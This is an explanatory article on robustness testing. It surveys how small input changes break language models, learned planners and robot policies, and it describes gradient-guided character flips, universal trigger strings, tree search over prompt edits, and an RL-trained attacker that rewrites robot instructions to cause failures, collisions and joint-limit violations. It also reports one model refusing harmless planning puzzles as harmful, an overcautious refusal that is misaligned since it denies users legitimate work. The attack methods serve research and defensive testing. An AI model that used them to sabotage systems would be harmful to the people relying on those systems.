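# Small Input Changes That Break Learned Planners and Instruction-Following Models

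## What is attacked and what counts as a small change

In machine learning, a perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a model's input. Researchers use perturbations to check whether a model that scores well on a standard test still scores well when a name, a spelling or a single sentence of the input changes. The practice goes back at least to 2004, when researchers studied attacks on simple spam filters. It drew much wider attention about ten years later, after researchers found that changes too faint for a person to see could make image classifiers switch their answers. Similar work on neural networks that process text followed. The results matter most where someone acts on the output, as with language models that write plans, assistants that follow written instructions, and robot policies that take a sentence as their command.

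A learned planner is a trained model that outputs a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal. A language model can serve as one when it is given a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal. The older tool is the classical planner, a search program that works on a formal description of the problem. Learned planners used to perform far worse than classical ones. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 small block-stacking problems, with one solved example in each prompt. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best of three classical planners solved 234. These results raise the question of how much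 a learned planner's success depends on the way a problem is written down.

An assistant is a language model that developers have trained further to carry out requests in ordinary language. Its answers are harder to grade than plans because a program can check a plan step by step, while grading an answer usually takes an answer key, a human judge or a second model to score it.

The robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires both visual input and a natural-language instruction and that generates control commands directly. This definition excludes systems in which a language model only picks from a set of ready-made skills. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where the observation oₜ contains the camera images, the instruction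 and the robot's readings of its own joints, and Aₜ is a chunk of the next few actions. A VLA runs in closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the model observes next, so an early wrong movement alters all the later images. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) counts a task as complete when the state of the world matches the intent of the instruction. By that standard, two differently worded instructions with the same intent require the same result.

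Prompt injection and jailbreaks are instead meant to make a model follow an outsider's instructions or ignore its rules. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives them their own attack classes.

### A planning problem to check by hand

The effect of a small change is easiest to see in planning, because the correct answer has an exact definition. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a test suite for language models, defines a planning problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩ of a domain, a start state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that currently hold. The domain defines the possible facts and actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen), add effects (facts it makes true) and delete effects (facts it makes false). Executing action *a* in state *s* produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is the old state minus the deleted facts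 plus the added ones. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and every goal fact holds at the end.

The standard notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. A PDDL problem consists of a domain file, which lists the kinds of fact and the actions, and a task file, which lists the objects, the start state and the goal. A validator, such as VAL, uses both files to check whether a proposed plan works.

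Blocksworld, a common test domain, has one hand, some blocks, a table and four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up *x* | *x* clear, *x* on table, hand empty | holding *x* | *x* clear, *x* on table, hand empty |
| put down *x* | holding *x* | *x* clear, *x* on table, hand empty | holding *x* |
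| stack *x* on *y* | holding *x*, *y* clear | *x* on *y*, *x* clear, hand empty | holding *x*, *y* clear |
| unstack *x* from *y* | *x* on *y*, *x* clear, hand empty | holding *x*, *y* clear | *x* on *y*, *x* clear, hand empty |

Take three blocks. The red block is on the blue block, the blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on the blue block. This plan works:

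1. Unstack red from blue. Red is clear and the hand is empty, so the action is allowed, and it leaves blue clear.
2. Put down red. The hand is empty again.
3. Pick up orange, which is clear and on the table.
4. Stack orange on blue, which has been clear since step 1.

No shorter plan works, because red has to come off blue and the hand has to let go of red before it can lift orange. Stacking red on orange in step 2 would also free the hand, but it would cover orange, which has to move next.

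### Four changes to the same problem

Obfuscation replaces meaningful names with random or misleading ones while keeping the logic. In Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version of the domain that Valmeekam and colleagues used in 2023, "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". Suppose the facts are renamed too, and the red, blue and orange blocks become objects *a*, *b* and *c*. The correct plan is now to feast *a* from *b*, succumb *a*, attack *c* and overcome *c* from *b*, which translates back to the same four steps as before. Obfuscation makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses names only to tell one symbol from another.

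Another small change keeps the original names and adds a sentence such as "The orange block is older than the red one." No action in the table has a precondition or effect that mentions age, so the correct plan stays the same. This test of irrelevance is mechanical in PDDL but takes judgement in plain English. No action in the table mentions glue either, but a sensible reader would not ignore the sentence "The orange block is glued to the table."

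A misspelling is the third case. If the goal asks for the "ornage block" on the blue one, the phrase can only mean the orange block, so the plan again stays the same. This holds only if the error does not spell the name of something else in the problem.

The last change alters one fact, putting the red block on the orange block instead of the blue one. This takes one word in English, but in PDDL the list of clear blocks must change too, since blue is now clear and orange is not. The old plan fails at its first step, which unstacks red from blue. A correct plan starts by unstacking red from orange and keeps the other three steps.

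The first three edits preserve meaning, so the valid plan stays the same, up to renaming. The fourth changes the problem itself, so a model that repeats its earlier answer is wrong. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, named the two opposite faults. An oversensitive model changes its answer when the meaning has not changed, while an overstable model treats two inputs as equivalent although their meanings differ. A test that uses only one kind of change can miss the other fault. For example, a program that had memorised the four-step plan and always printed it would pass the tests with the extra sentence and the misspelling, but fail the one with the altered fact.

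Adding an irrelevant sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged, so it counts as a meaning-preserving change. But the fault it exposes can be overstability, in which the model mistakes a sentence that resembles the question for one that answers it.

### Early attacks on text models

Jia and Liang set out to exploit that fault. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They ended a paragraph with an added sentence that looked like an answer but was about something else. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name and "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Crowd workers had corrected the grammar of the added sentences and removed any that contradicted the true answer. Across sixteen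 published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the failures were answers taken from the added sentence, so the models were not simply confused by a longer text.

Two later papers chose the change using the model's gradients, which measure how its error responds to each part of the input. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a news classifier that read text character by character, using gradients to estimate which character edits would increase its error most. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved one story about Soweto from World news to Science and Technology, at 95% confidence. Crowd workers who sorted a mixture of clean and altered stories did almost as well on the altered ones, with a median accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 87.49%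 on the clean ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looked for a single string that would work on any input. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the string could be one word. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on the pairs where it did follow. The models had learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction because the word was a strong cue for it in the training data.

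### Permitted variants and the scores taken over them

All of these experiments allow some changes and forbid others. For an input *x*, let T(*x*) be the set of permitted variants. It might contain every consistent renaming of a planning problem, every paraphrase that a human judge accepts, or every string within two typing errors of the original. Let *v*(*x*′) be 1 if the model's output is correct for the variant *x*′ and 0 if it is not. Over *n* test inputs, two accuracies follow:

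average-case accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [mean of *v*(*x*′) over typical *x*′ in T(*x*ᵢ)]

worst-case accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [minimum of *v*(*x*′) over all *x*′ in T(*x*ᵢ)]

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. If every problem has ten equally typical variants and the model fails on one of each ten, its average-case accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. The gap was smaller in Jia and Liang's experiment. On their four main models, adding a randomly chosen distracting sentence lowered the average F1 score from 75.7% to about 43%, and choosing the most damaging of up to five candidate sentences lowered it to 31.3%. For open-ended requests, *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that the best score of an older assistant, Llama-2-13b-chat, could be twice its worst on prompts that meant the same thing.

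Worst-case accuracy can be too low because the minimum also counts ordinary slips. In Jia and Liang's test, people scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with a random distractor and 79.5 when only the worst of the candidates counted. Most of that last drop came from people having several chances to make a mistake, rather than from the distractors. Measured worst-case accuracy can also be too high, because nobody can try every change in a large T(*x*) and the best attack so far may not be the strongest. Widening T(*x*) can lower the true value but never raise it, so figures from studies with different rules are hard to compare.

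A common rule limits the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Ebrahimi and colleagues set a related limit, allowing changes to at most 10% of a text's characters. Edit distance is easy to compute but a poor guide to meaning. Renaming everything in Blocksworld changes most of the text but leaves the problem the same. In PDDL, with *a*, *b* and *c* standing for the red, blue and orange blocks, changing the goal from (on c b) to (on c a) is a single edit, but it shortens the correct plan to two steps, picking up the orange block and stacking it on the red one. Experimenters therefore impose extra conditions. When Ebrahimi and colleagues moved from changing characters to changing whole words, which can turn "good" into "bad", they required the new word to be close in meaning and the same part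 of speech. Under those conditions they could fool a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also includes knowledge of the training data, and NIST recognises "gray-box" attacks in between. Black-box attacks are the more realistic threat to a commercial system, while white-box attacks give a better idea of the worst case.

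An attacker without access to the target model can build a perturbation on another model and try it on the target. How well perturbations transfer from one model to another varies a good deal. Jia and Liang's grammatical distractors, chosen to damage one model, lowered the score of a second model with a different design from 75.5 to 40.3, nearly as low as the 34.3 it reached when attacked directly. Strings of unrelated words did more damage in direct attacks but transferred less well. They lowered the second model's score to 4.8 when chosen against it, but only to 57.1 when chosen against the first model.

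The last measure, attack success rate, is the share of eligible cases in which an attack produces the intended failure. Papers differ in which cases are eligible and what counts as a success. Many researchers count only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack. Wallace and colleagues counted every SQuAD question of a given type, and they scored a success only when the model returned one exact phrase chosen in advance. Their trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time. HotFlip had a 98.16% success rate against an undefended classifier, but any wrong label counted as a success.

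## How attackers search for a change that breaks a model

Worst-case accuracy depends on the most damaging permitted variant of each input, and an attacker has to find that variant among a great many harmless ones. The search has the same form whatever the model:

maximise F(x′) over all x′ in T(x), subject to cost(x, x′) ≤ B

F measures how badly the model fails on the variant, cost measures the size of the edit, and B is the edit budget, such as a maximum number of changed characters. The simplest F is 1 − *v*(x′), which equals 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. Depending on T(x), the search can look for misspellings, new action names in a planning problem, or an irrelevant sentence that disrupts the model's reasoning.

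Trying every possible edit soon becomes impossible as the number of changed letters grows. An instruction of 50 letters has 1,250 variants with one letter replaced, 765,625 with two and about 306 million with three. An F that only takes the values 0 and 1 also doesn't show which unsuccessful edits came close. Attackers therefore use a graded score to decide what to try next, and search methods differ mainly in where that score comes from. Attackers are also limited in how many times they can run the model.

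### Gradient-guided substitution

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each character as a one-hot vector, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Replacing character *a* with *b* at position *i* moves the 1 from one slot to another. The first-order estimate of the resulting change in the loss J is

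ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

The estimated change in loss from replacing one character with another is the slope of the loss in the new character's slot minus the slope in the old character's slot. A forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes all the slopes, so two passes give an estimate for every possible substitution in the text. Insertions and deletions take a longer sum, because they shift every later character in the word by one place.

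The gradient estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate, but that rate can change over a full substitution of one character for another. For example, let *z* run from 0 (the old character) to 1 (the new one), and suppose that the loss changes by *z* − *z*². The slope at *z* = 0 is 1, so the estimated rise is 1, but the loss at *z* = 1 is the same as at the start. The first edit also changes the slopes, so the original estimates may be less accurate for a second edit. Gradients are therefore good for shortlisting edits, but the attacker still has to run the model on the edited texts to find out their effect.

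HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses beam search to choose successive edits. It keeps the *b* most promising partly edited texts, computes fresh gradients for each, adds another edit and repeats for up to *r* edits. This takes about *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact effect of every substitution at every stage would take about *br* × L × |V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a beam of 10, five edits, 200 characters and 70 symbols, that is 700,000 forward passes, compared with 50 forward and 50 backward passes for HotFlip.

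With a beam search of width 10, HotFlip made the news classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. When the attack only needed a wrong label with at least 50% confidence, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average. An attacker who made random character changes and looked only at the model's outputs was much less effective.

Wallace and colleagues adapted the estimate to search for a single string that works on any input. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Replacing a token in the string changes its embedding from eᵢ to e′ and changes the loss L by roughly (e′ − eᵢ) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient at eᵢ. Here L is the loss for the answer the attacker wants, so the attacker looks for the replacement with the most negative value. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradient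 over a batch of inputs so that the string would work on all of them.

The attacker starts with a dummy string, such as "the" repeated several times. At each position, the attacker uses the formula to rank the whole vocabulary, which takes less computation than one run of the model. The attacker then inserts the best few candidates, measures their actual loss on the batch, and keeps the strings that do best. Repeating this over more batches produces a short, usually meaningless string.

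One such three-word string cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express an opinion, because adding "amazing" to a bad review would be a poor test. A one-word string lowered the accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word string lowered it to 13%.

The attacker needs the weights only while searching, and the resulting strings can also work on models that weren't used in the search. Wallace and colleagues tested this with three models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They averaged the gradients of two models to find the strings and kept the third out of the search. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, the strings lowered the third model's accuracy slightly more than that of the other two.

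Gradient search is harder to apply to planners and robots, even when the weights are available. A plan validator reports only whether a plan is valid, and that result has no useful gradient. A robot's success depends on how the world or a simulator responds to each movement, and the attacker usually cannot differentiate through that response. Attackers can instead change the input, run the system and observe the result.

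### Tree search against language-model planners

Safety engineers already had a method for this kind of search, called adaptive stress testing. Kochenderfer and co-authors describe it as a search in simulation for the most likely path to a failure. It treats the system as a black box, and its uses include aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models that choose actions from a written description of their surroundings.

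Their main test was a simulated four-lane highway. The prompt lists the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the model's own car and of the five nearest vehicles. The model then chooses to keep going, change lane to the left or right, accelerate or decelerate. The attacker can make nine edits:

- tell the model to drive cautiously, or tell it to drive fast when that is safe (two edits, of which it uses one)
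- leave out one of the four kinds of sensor reading (four edits)
- remove the worked examples from the prompt
- add small random errors to the readings
- shuffle the order of the details

Each prompt must include at least one kind of reading, which leaves 15 combinations of readings. Pairing each of these with the 16 combinations of the other settings gives 240 prompts for each traffic situation.

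Only the shuffling clearly preserves the input's meaning. A driver who no longer knows the other cars' speeds, or who has new instructions about driving style, may be right to choose differently. A changed decision is therefore not always a mistake by the model, and the method is best understood as a test of how a planner handles faulty sensors and altered prompts together.

The search freezes the simulator at one moment and treats the edits as branches of a tree. Monte Carlo tree search walks down from the root again and again. It mostly follows edits that have paid off before, but sometimes tries neglected ones. When it reaches a new prompt, it collects five decisions from the planner and scores them. The reward for an edit is the change in score that it causes. One of the scores is normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement:

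H = −(1/log 5) Σₐ pₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the share of the five answers that choose action *a*. Five identical answers score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.31 and five different answers score 1. The attacker does not have to know the right decision, which is convenient, but H is also 0 when the planner chooses to crash five times out of five. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore tried a score based on the simulator's own reward as well, which favours speed and penalises collisions.

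The searches covered 20 varied traffic situations for each of three small open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3.0 8B. For searches guided by entropy, the table gives the average share of visited prompts whose five answers included at least three different actions.

| Search | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 240 prompts | 61% | 53% | 24% |
| About 60 prompts, up to seven edits deep | 64% | 54% | 18% |
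| About 60 prompts, up to five edits deep | 61% | 51% | 27% |

Qwen was clearly the most stable of the three. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that searching a quarter of the prompts can replace a full search. This holds for estimating how often a planner is unstable. But 60 prompts picked at random would, on average, give the same shares as the full set, so these figures alone do not show that the tree search was better than random selection at finding the worst prompts.

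A tree shows how edits interact, which testing them one at a time would miss. In one situation, Llama's answers were split when it had the cautious instruction and no worked examples. Shuffling the details made all five answers agree. Also leaving out the lane information split them again, almost as widely as possible. Elsewhere in the same tree, leaving out the lane information made divided answers unanimous.

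The driving situation affected Qwen's answers at least as much as the wording of the prompt. When another car was merging close by, Qwen gave three or more different actions on 33 prompts, switching between moving left and slowing down. Its answer was always to slow down, however the search changed the prompt, when its car was already in the right-hand lane and another vehicle was ahead to the left.

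The clearest evidence about a meaning-preserving change comes from an earlier stage of the study, in which Chakraborty and colleagues made the edits by hand. Shuffling the details drastically affected how often DeepSeek-R1 14B and Llama departed from their original decisions, with or without sensor noise. Some of these departures would have happened anyway, because the models chose their words partly at random.

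Disagreement was a weak predictor of bad driving. Chakraborty and colleagues used their trees to pick prompts for Qwen over ten closed-loop episodes. Prompts picked for high or low entropy made no clear difference to the simulator's reward. Prompts picked by reward could produce fast driving or crashes, but could not produce crashes reliably. The researchers attributed this to having only 20 situations to draw on.

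They also ran preliminary tests of Qwen on two other tasks. When steering a robot through a simulated crowd, Qwen responded to many of the edits by moving the robot away from the goal, towards people or faster than the speed limit. In one moon-landing situation, leaving out the lander's position consistently led to poor choices.

Collecting five answers to each of all 240 prompts in 20 situations takes 24,000 responses. Chakraborty and colleagues put the cost at $95 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025. The labour is harder to reduce, since they had to write the rules for generating prompts by hand for each new task.

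When the correct answer is known, a tree search can look directly for changes that cause errors. In *Adaptive Distraction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) search for irrelevant context that leads a model to answer a question wrongly. They score each variant by how often the model still answers correctly, with a penalty for depth in the tree, and count a variant as successful only when every sampled answer is wrong. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also generate variants automatically, for mathematics problems.

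### Training a model to attack

All these searches except the one for universal strings start from scratch with each new input. *White-to-Black* (2019) identifies this as the main drawback of HotFlip. The paper describes running HotFlip on many texts and training a second network on the results, so that this network could attack without access to the target's gradients.

A trained attacker can also learn from its own attempts. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to edit the instructions given to robots. The model receives an instruction and information about the task, then alternates between written reasoning and calls to editing tools. Character tools introduce typing errors; token tools replace, remove or add words; and prompt tools insert a whole clause, such as an extra condition or a request to check something first.

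The attacker makes each edit in two steps. It first makes a "find" call, which returns the words or character positions it could change and guidance on choosing among them. After choosing, it makes an "apply" call to carry out the edit. The attacker may use the tools up to four times and change at most 200 characters, which is enough to replace a short instruction entirely.

The robot's policy first carries out the original instruction in a simulator, then the edited one. Comparing the two runs gives a reward:

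R = R_O − λP

R_O measures success at the attacker's objective, P is a penalty that grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters, and λ is its weight. Wu and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of three objectives. For task failure, R_O is 1 if the robot succeeds with the original instruction and fails with the edited one, and 0 otherwise. For longer execution, R_O rises with the number of extra steps. For constraint violations, it rises with additional collisions, excessive force, abnormal movements and joints pushed past their limits. An attacker that makes no edit receives a fixed negative reward.

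#### Learning from a group of attempts

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in work on mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs some standard for deciding whether a reward was better than expected. Many methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. GRPO does without one. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out, it samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

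Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i*. Training makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with a negative advantage. Two other terms limit how much a single update can change the model and how far the model can drift from its starting point.

Suppose the attacker edits one instruction in four different ways, and only one edit makes the robot fail. Ignoring the penalty, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. One success in eight attempts would get 2.65, so a rarer success counts for more. The drawback is that the method needs many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far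 more samples per prompt than related methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. In SABER, each attempt includes a complete simulated robot run.

If all four edits make the robot fail, their rewards differ only in the penalty P, so training favours the smallest edit. This is useful because the attacker learns to make changes that are hard to notice. But if none of the edits works, training still favours the smallest one, and the attacker can learn to make small changes that don't make the robot fail.

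Something like this seems to have happened when Wu and colleagues used GRPO alone. Their attacker lowered one robot policy's success rate by only 8.7 percentage points. The drop was 16.7 points when, before using GRPO, they trained the attacker to imitate sample attacks produced with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which gave it some workable edits to improve on.

#### Results on six robot policies

Wu and colleagues trained the attackers against one VLA, π0.5, on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They trained on seven tasks from each of its four suites and tested on three others per suite, with five episodes per task. They tested the attackers against π0.5 and five other VLAs, two of which produce explicit reasoning. All figures below are averages over the six VLAs.

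| Objective | Original instruction | Edited instruction | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure | 93.9% success | 73.3% success | 13.0 |
| Longer execution | 183.7 steps | 282.3 steps | 122.1 |
| Constraint violations | 617.8 per episode | 822.6 per episode | 64.0 |

Success fell by 20.6 percentage points, or 74 additional failures in 360 episodes. Nearly all the models were affected to a similar degree, with drops ranging from 15.0 to 26.7 points. The attacker was trained on π0.5, but π0.5's success rate fell by 16.7 points, less than the average, so the attacker had not just learned to exploit weaknesses specific to that model.

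The suites differed much more. Success fell from 100% to 51.1% in the Goal suite and by 8.9 to 15.5 points in the other three. Each model had only 15 episodes per suite, so the results for individual models are rough: a single failure changes a model's score on a suite by 6.7 points.

The other two objectives overlap with the first. A robot that cannot finish may keep moving until time runs out, which lengthens the episode and leaves more time for collisions. Constraint violations hardly changed in two of the suites, and in one of those the InternVLA-M1 policy had far fewer with the edited instructions than with the originals.

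A larger doubt is whether the edits preserve the instruction's meaning. The token tools can delete a word or swap an object's attribute, which can change the task the instruction describes. Token edits came to dominate the attacks during training, especially for task failure. The reward counts a failure whenever the robot does not complete the original task, even if it correctly obeyed an altered instruction. The 20.6 points therefore cannot all be attributed to changes that preserve meaning.

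Training reduced the size of the attacker's edits more than it increased the damage they did. Wu and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-5 mini the same tools, and it lowered π0.5's task success by 14.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker. With 60 test episodes, that is a difference of about one episode. But averaged over the three objectives, GPT-5 mini changed 169 characters per attack, while the trained attacker changed 76. Wu and colleagues did not test random edits of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage depended on choosing the edits well.

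### Access and cost

The methods also divide the work differently between preparation and attack.

| Method | Access | Guiding score | Cost for a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Weights and gradients | Estimated rise in loss | About *br* forward and *br* backward passes |
| Universal string (Wallace and colleagues) | Weights and gradients of the target or a similar model, during the search | Loss for the wanted answer, over many inputs | None after the search |
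| Tree search (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Outputs, plus a simulator | Disagreement or simulator reward | About 300 responses for 60 prompts |
| SABER (Wu and colleagues) | Outputs, through simulated robot runs | Effect on the run, minus a penalty for visible edits | Up to four tool uses, after training |

For a single input, a fresh search usually takes less compute than training an attacker. Training becomes more worthwhile when a developer wants to test thousands of instructions, or several models that might share a weakness. An attack that takes little compute per input can still make large edits, and finding subtler ones often takes more queries. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a prompt search that redirected robots with an average of 3.4 character edits per success, and a tighter edit limit required running the robot's policy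 more often.

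## Renaming the actions and objects in a planning problem

Some of the instruction edits in the robot attacks may have changed the task itself. Renaming the symbols in a planning problem avoids that doubt, because it is possible to prove that the problem stays the same. Let σ be a renaming that gives every action, fact and object a new name of its own. Executing a renamed action in a renamed state gives the renamed result:

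(σ(s) \ del(σ(a))) ∪ add(σ(a)) = σ((s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a))

Preconditions carry over in the same way. Checking a plan one action at a time then shows that the plan is valid in the original problem exactly when its renamed version is valid in the renamed problem. The proof fails only if two symbols are given the same new name. If "clear" and "on table" both became "planet", a planner could no longer tell a block that was free to move from one resting on the table.

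A classical planner uses only operations like these, so renaming doesn't affect it. Drew McDermott relied on this in 1998 when he put disguised domains into the planning competition. According to Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), he wanted to check that the competing planners were domain-independent, with no built-in knowledge of particular puzzles.

During training, a language model learns which words tend to appear together. "Pick up" often comes before "holding", so the model can predict the effect of the action without using the rules in the prompt. Its training data may also have included many solved Blocksworld problems, which are easier for it to recall when the names are familiar. Random names remove both kinds of help, and they also require the model to find every unfamiliar name in the rules and copy it exactly into the plan.

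### Mystery Blocksworld

Valmeekam and colleagues included disguised domains in PlanBench to test whether language models were planning from the rules in the prompt or from general knowledge about blocks. Mystery Blocksworld renames both the actions and the facts. A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", holding a block is "pain", and one block "craves" the block beneath it. The rule for picking up a block becomes a rule for attacking an object, which requires province, planet and harmony, and causes pain. The ordinary meanings of these words fit part of the rule, since an attack does cause pain and end harmony, but they don't suggest that only a province can be attacked. A second disguised version uses random strings as names, which have no such associations.

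The 2023 study tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table shows how many it solved when the prompt was in English.

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example, with the state written out at each step | 214 | 54 | – |

The solved example used the same vocabulary as the problem, so it gave GPT-4 a pattern to follow. Writing out the states helped further, but GPT-4 still solved only 9% of the problems with misleading names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes with ordinary names probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should still work when the names change.

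In another experiment, they gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. In ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 starting from an empty one, so even GPT-4's wrong plans were often partly right. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans did not reduce the search: LPG needed 16.1 steps with them and 15.8 without. The study also gave ordinary Blocksworld problems to 50 people, 39 of whom found a valid plan, but it has no human score for Mystery Blocksworld.

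A score near zero can have several causes. GPT-3.5 declared most of the disguised problems unsolvable. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) fine-tuned a model for planning, but none of its plans for a disguised Blocksworld were valid. The model tended to ignore the new names and write actions from the ordinary domain. A plan that uses the old names cannot run in the disguised domain even if its steps are right, so the score of zero could reflect faulty planning or only a failure to use the new names.

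Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) ran a more gradual test in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless strings.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 16 |

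Qwen attempted every problem. Its additional failures came from malformed actions and from actions whose preconditions were not met. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall fall from 27 to 16 is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4's fall was much larger, leaving it with almost no successes. Qwen's problems were probably easier, since Debnath and colleagues included only those that a simple search could solve within a small computational limit.

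### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ten older models on the same 600 problems. The best older model solved 62.6% with ordinary names, but none reached 5% in Mystery Blocksworld. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused the disguised problems as harmful. Words like "attack" and "pain" may well have triggered the refusals.

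The larger of the two new models, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of those in Mystery Blocksworld. But the names in Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022, so o1's training data could have included them. The researchers therefore made a new version with random strings as names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of its problems. Not all of the further drop is due to the names, because the new version also presented the rules in PDDL instead of English. PDDL had been harder for GPT-4, which solved 106 ordinary problems in that format and 210 in English.

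The smaller o1-mini fell further, from 56.6% with ordinary names to 19.1% in Mystery Blocksworld and 3.5% with random strings. The effect also appeared outside Blocksworld. On 200 problems about moving packages by truck and plane, o1-preview fell from 94% with ordinary names to 52% with random ones.

o1-preview also took longer when names were replaced with random strings, averaging 111 seconds per problem compared with 40 seconds for ordinary Blocksworld problems. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in both sets, taking about 0.12 seconds for each. o1-preview also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems with random names impossible, which it never did with ordinary names.

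### Competition-level tasks with random names

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues used Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. To reduce the risk that a model had already seen the answers, they generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, using the settings of the 2023 planning competition. Each model received the domain and task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

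The researchers then replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string and ran the models again.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
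| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

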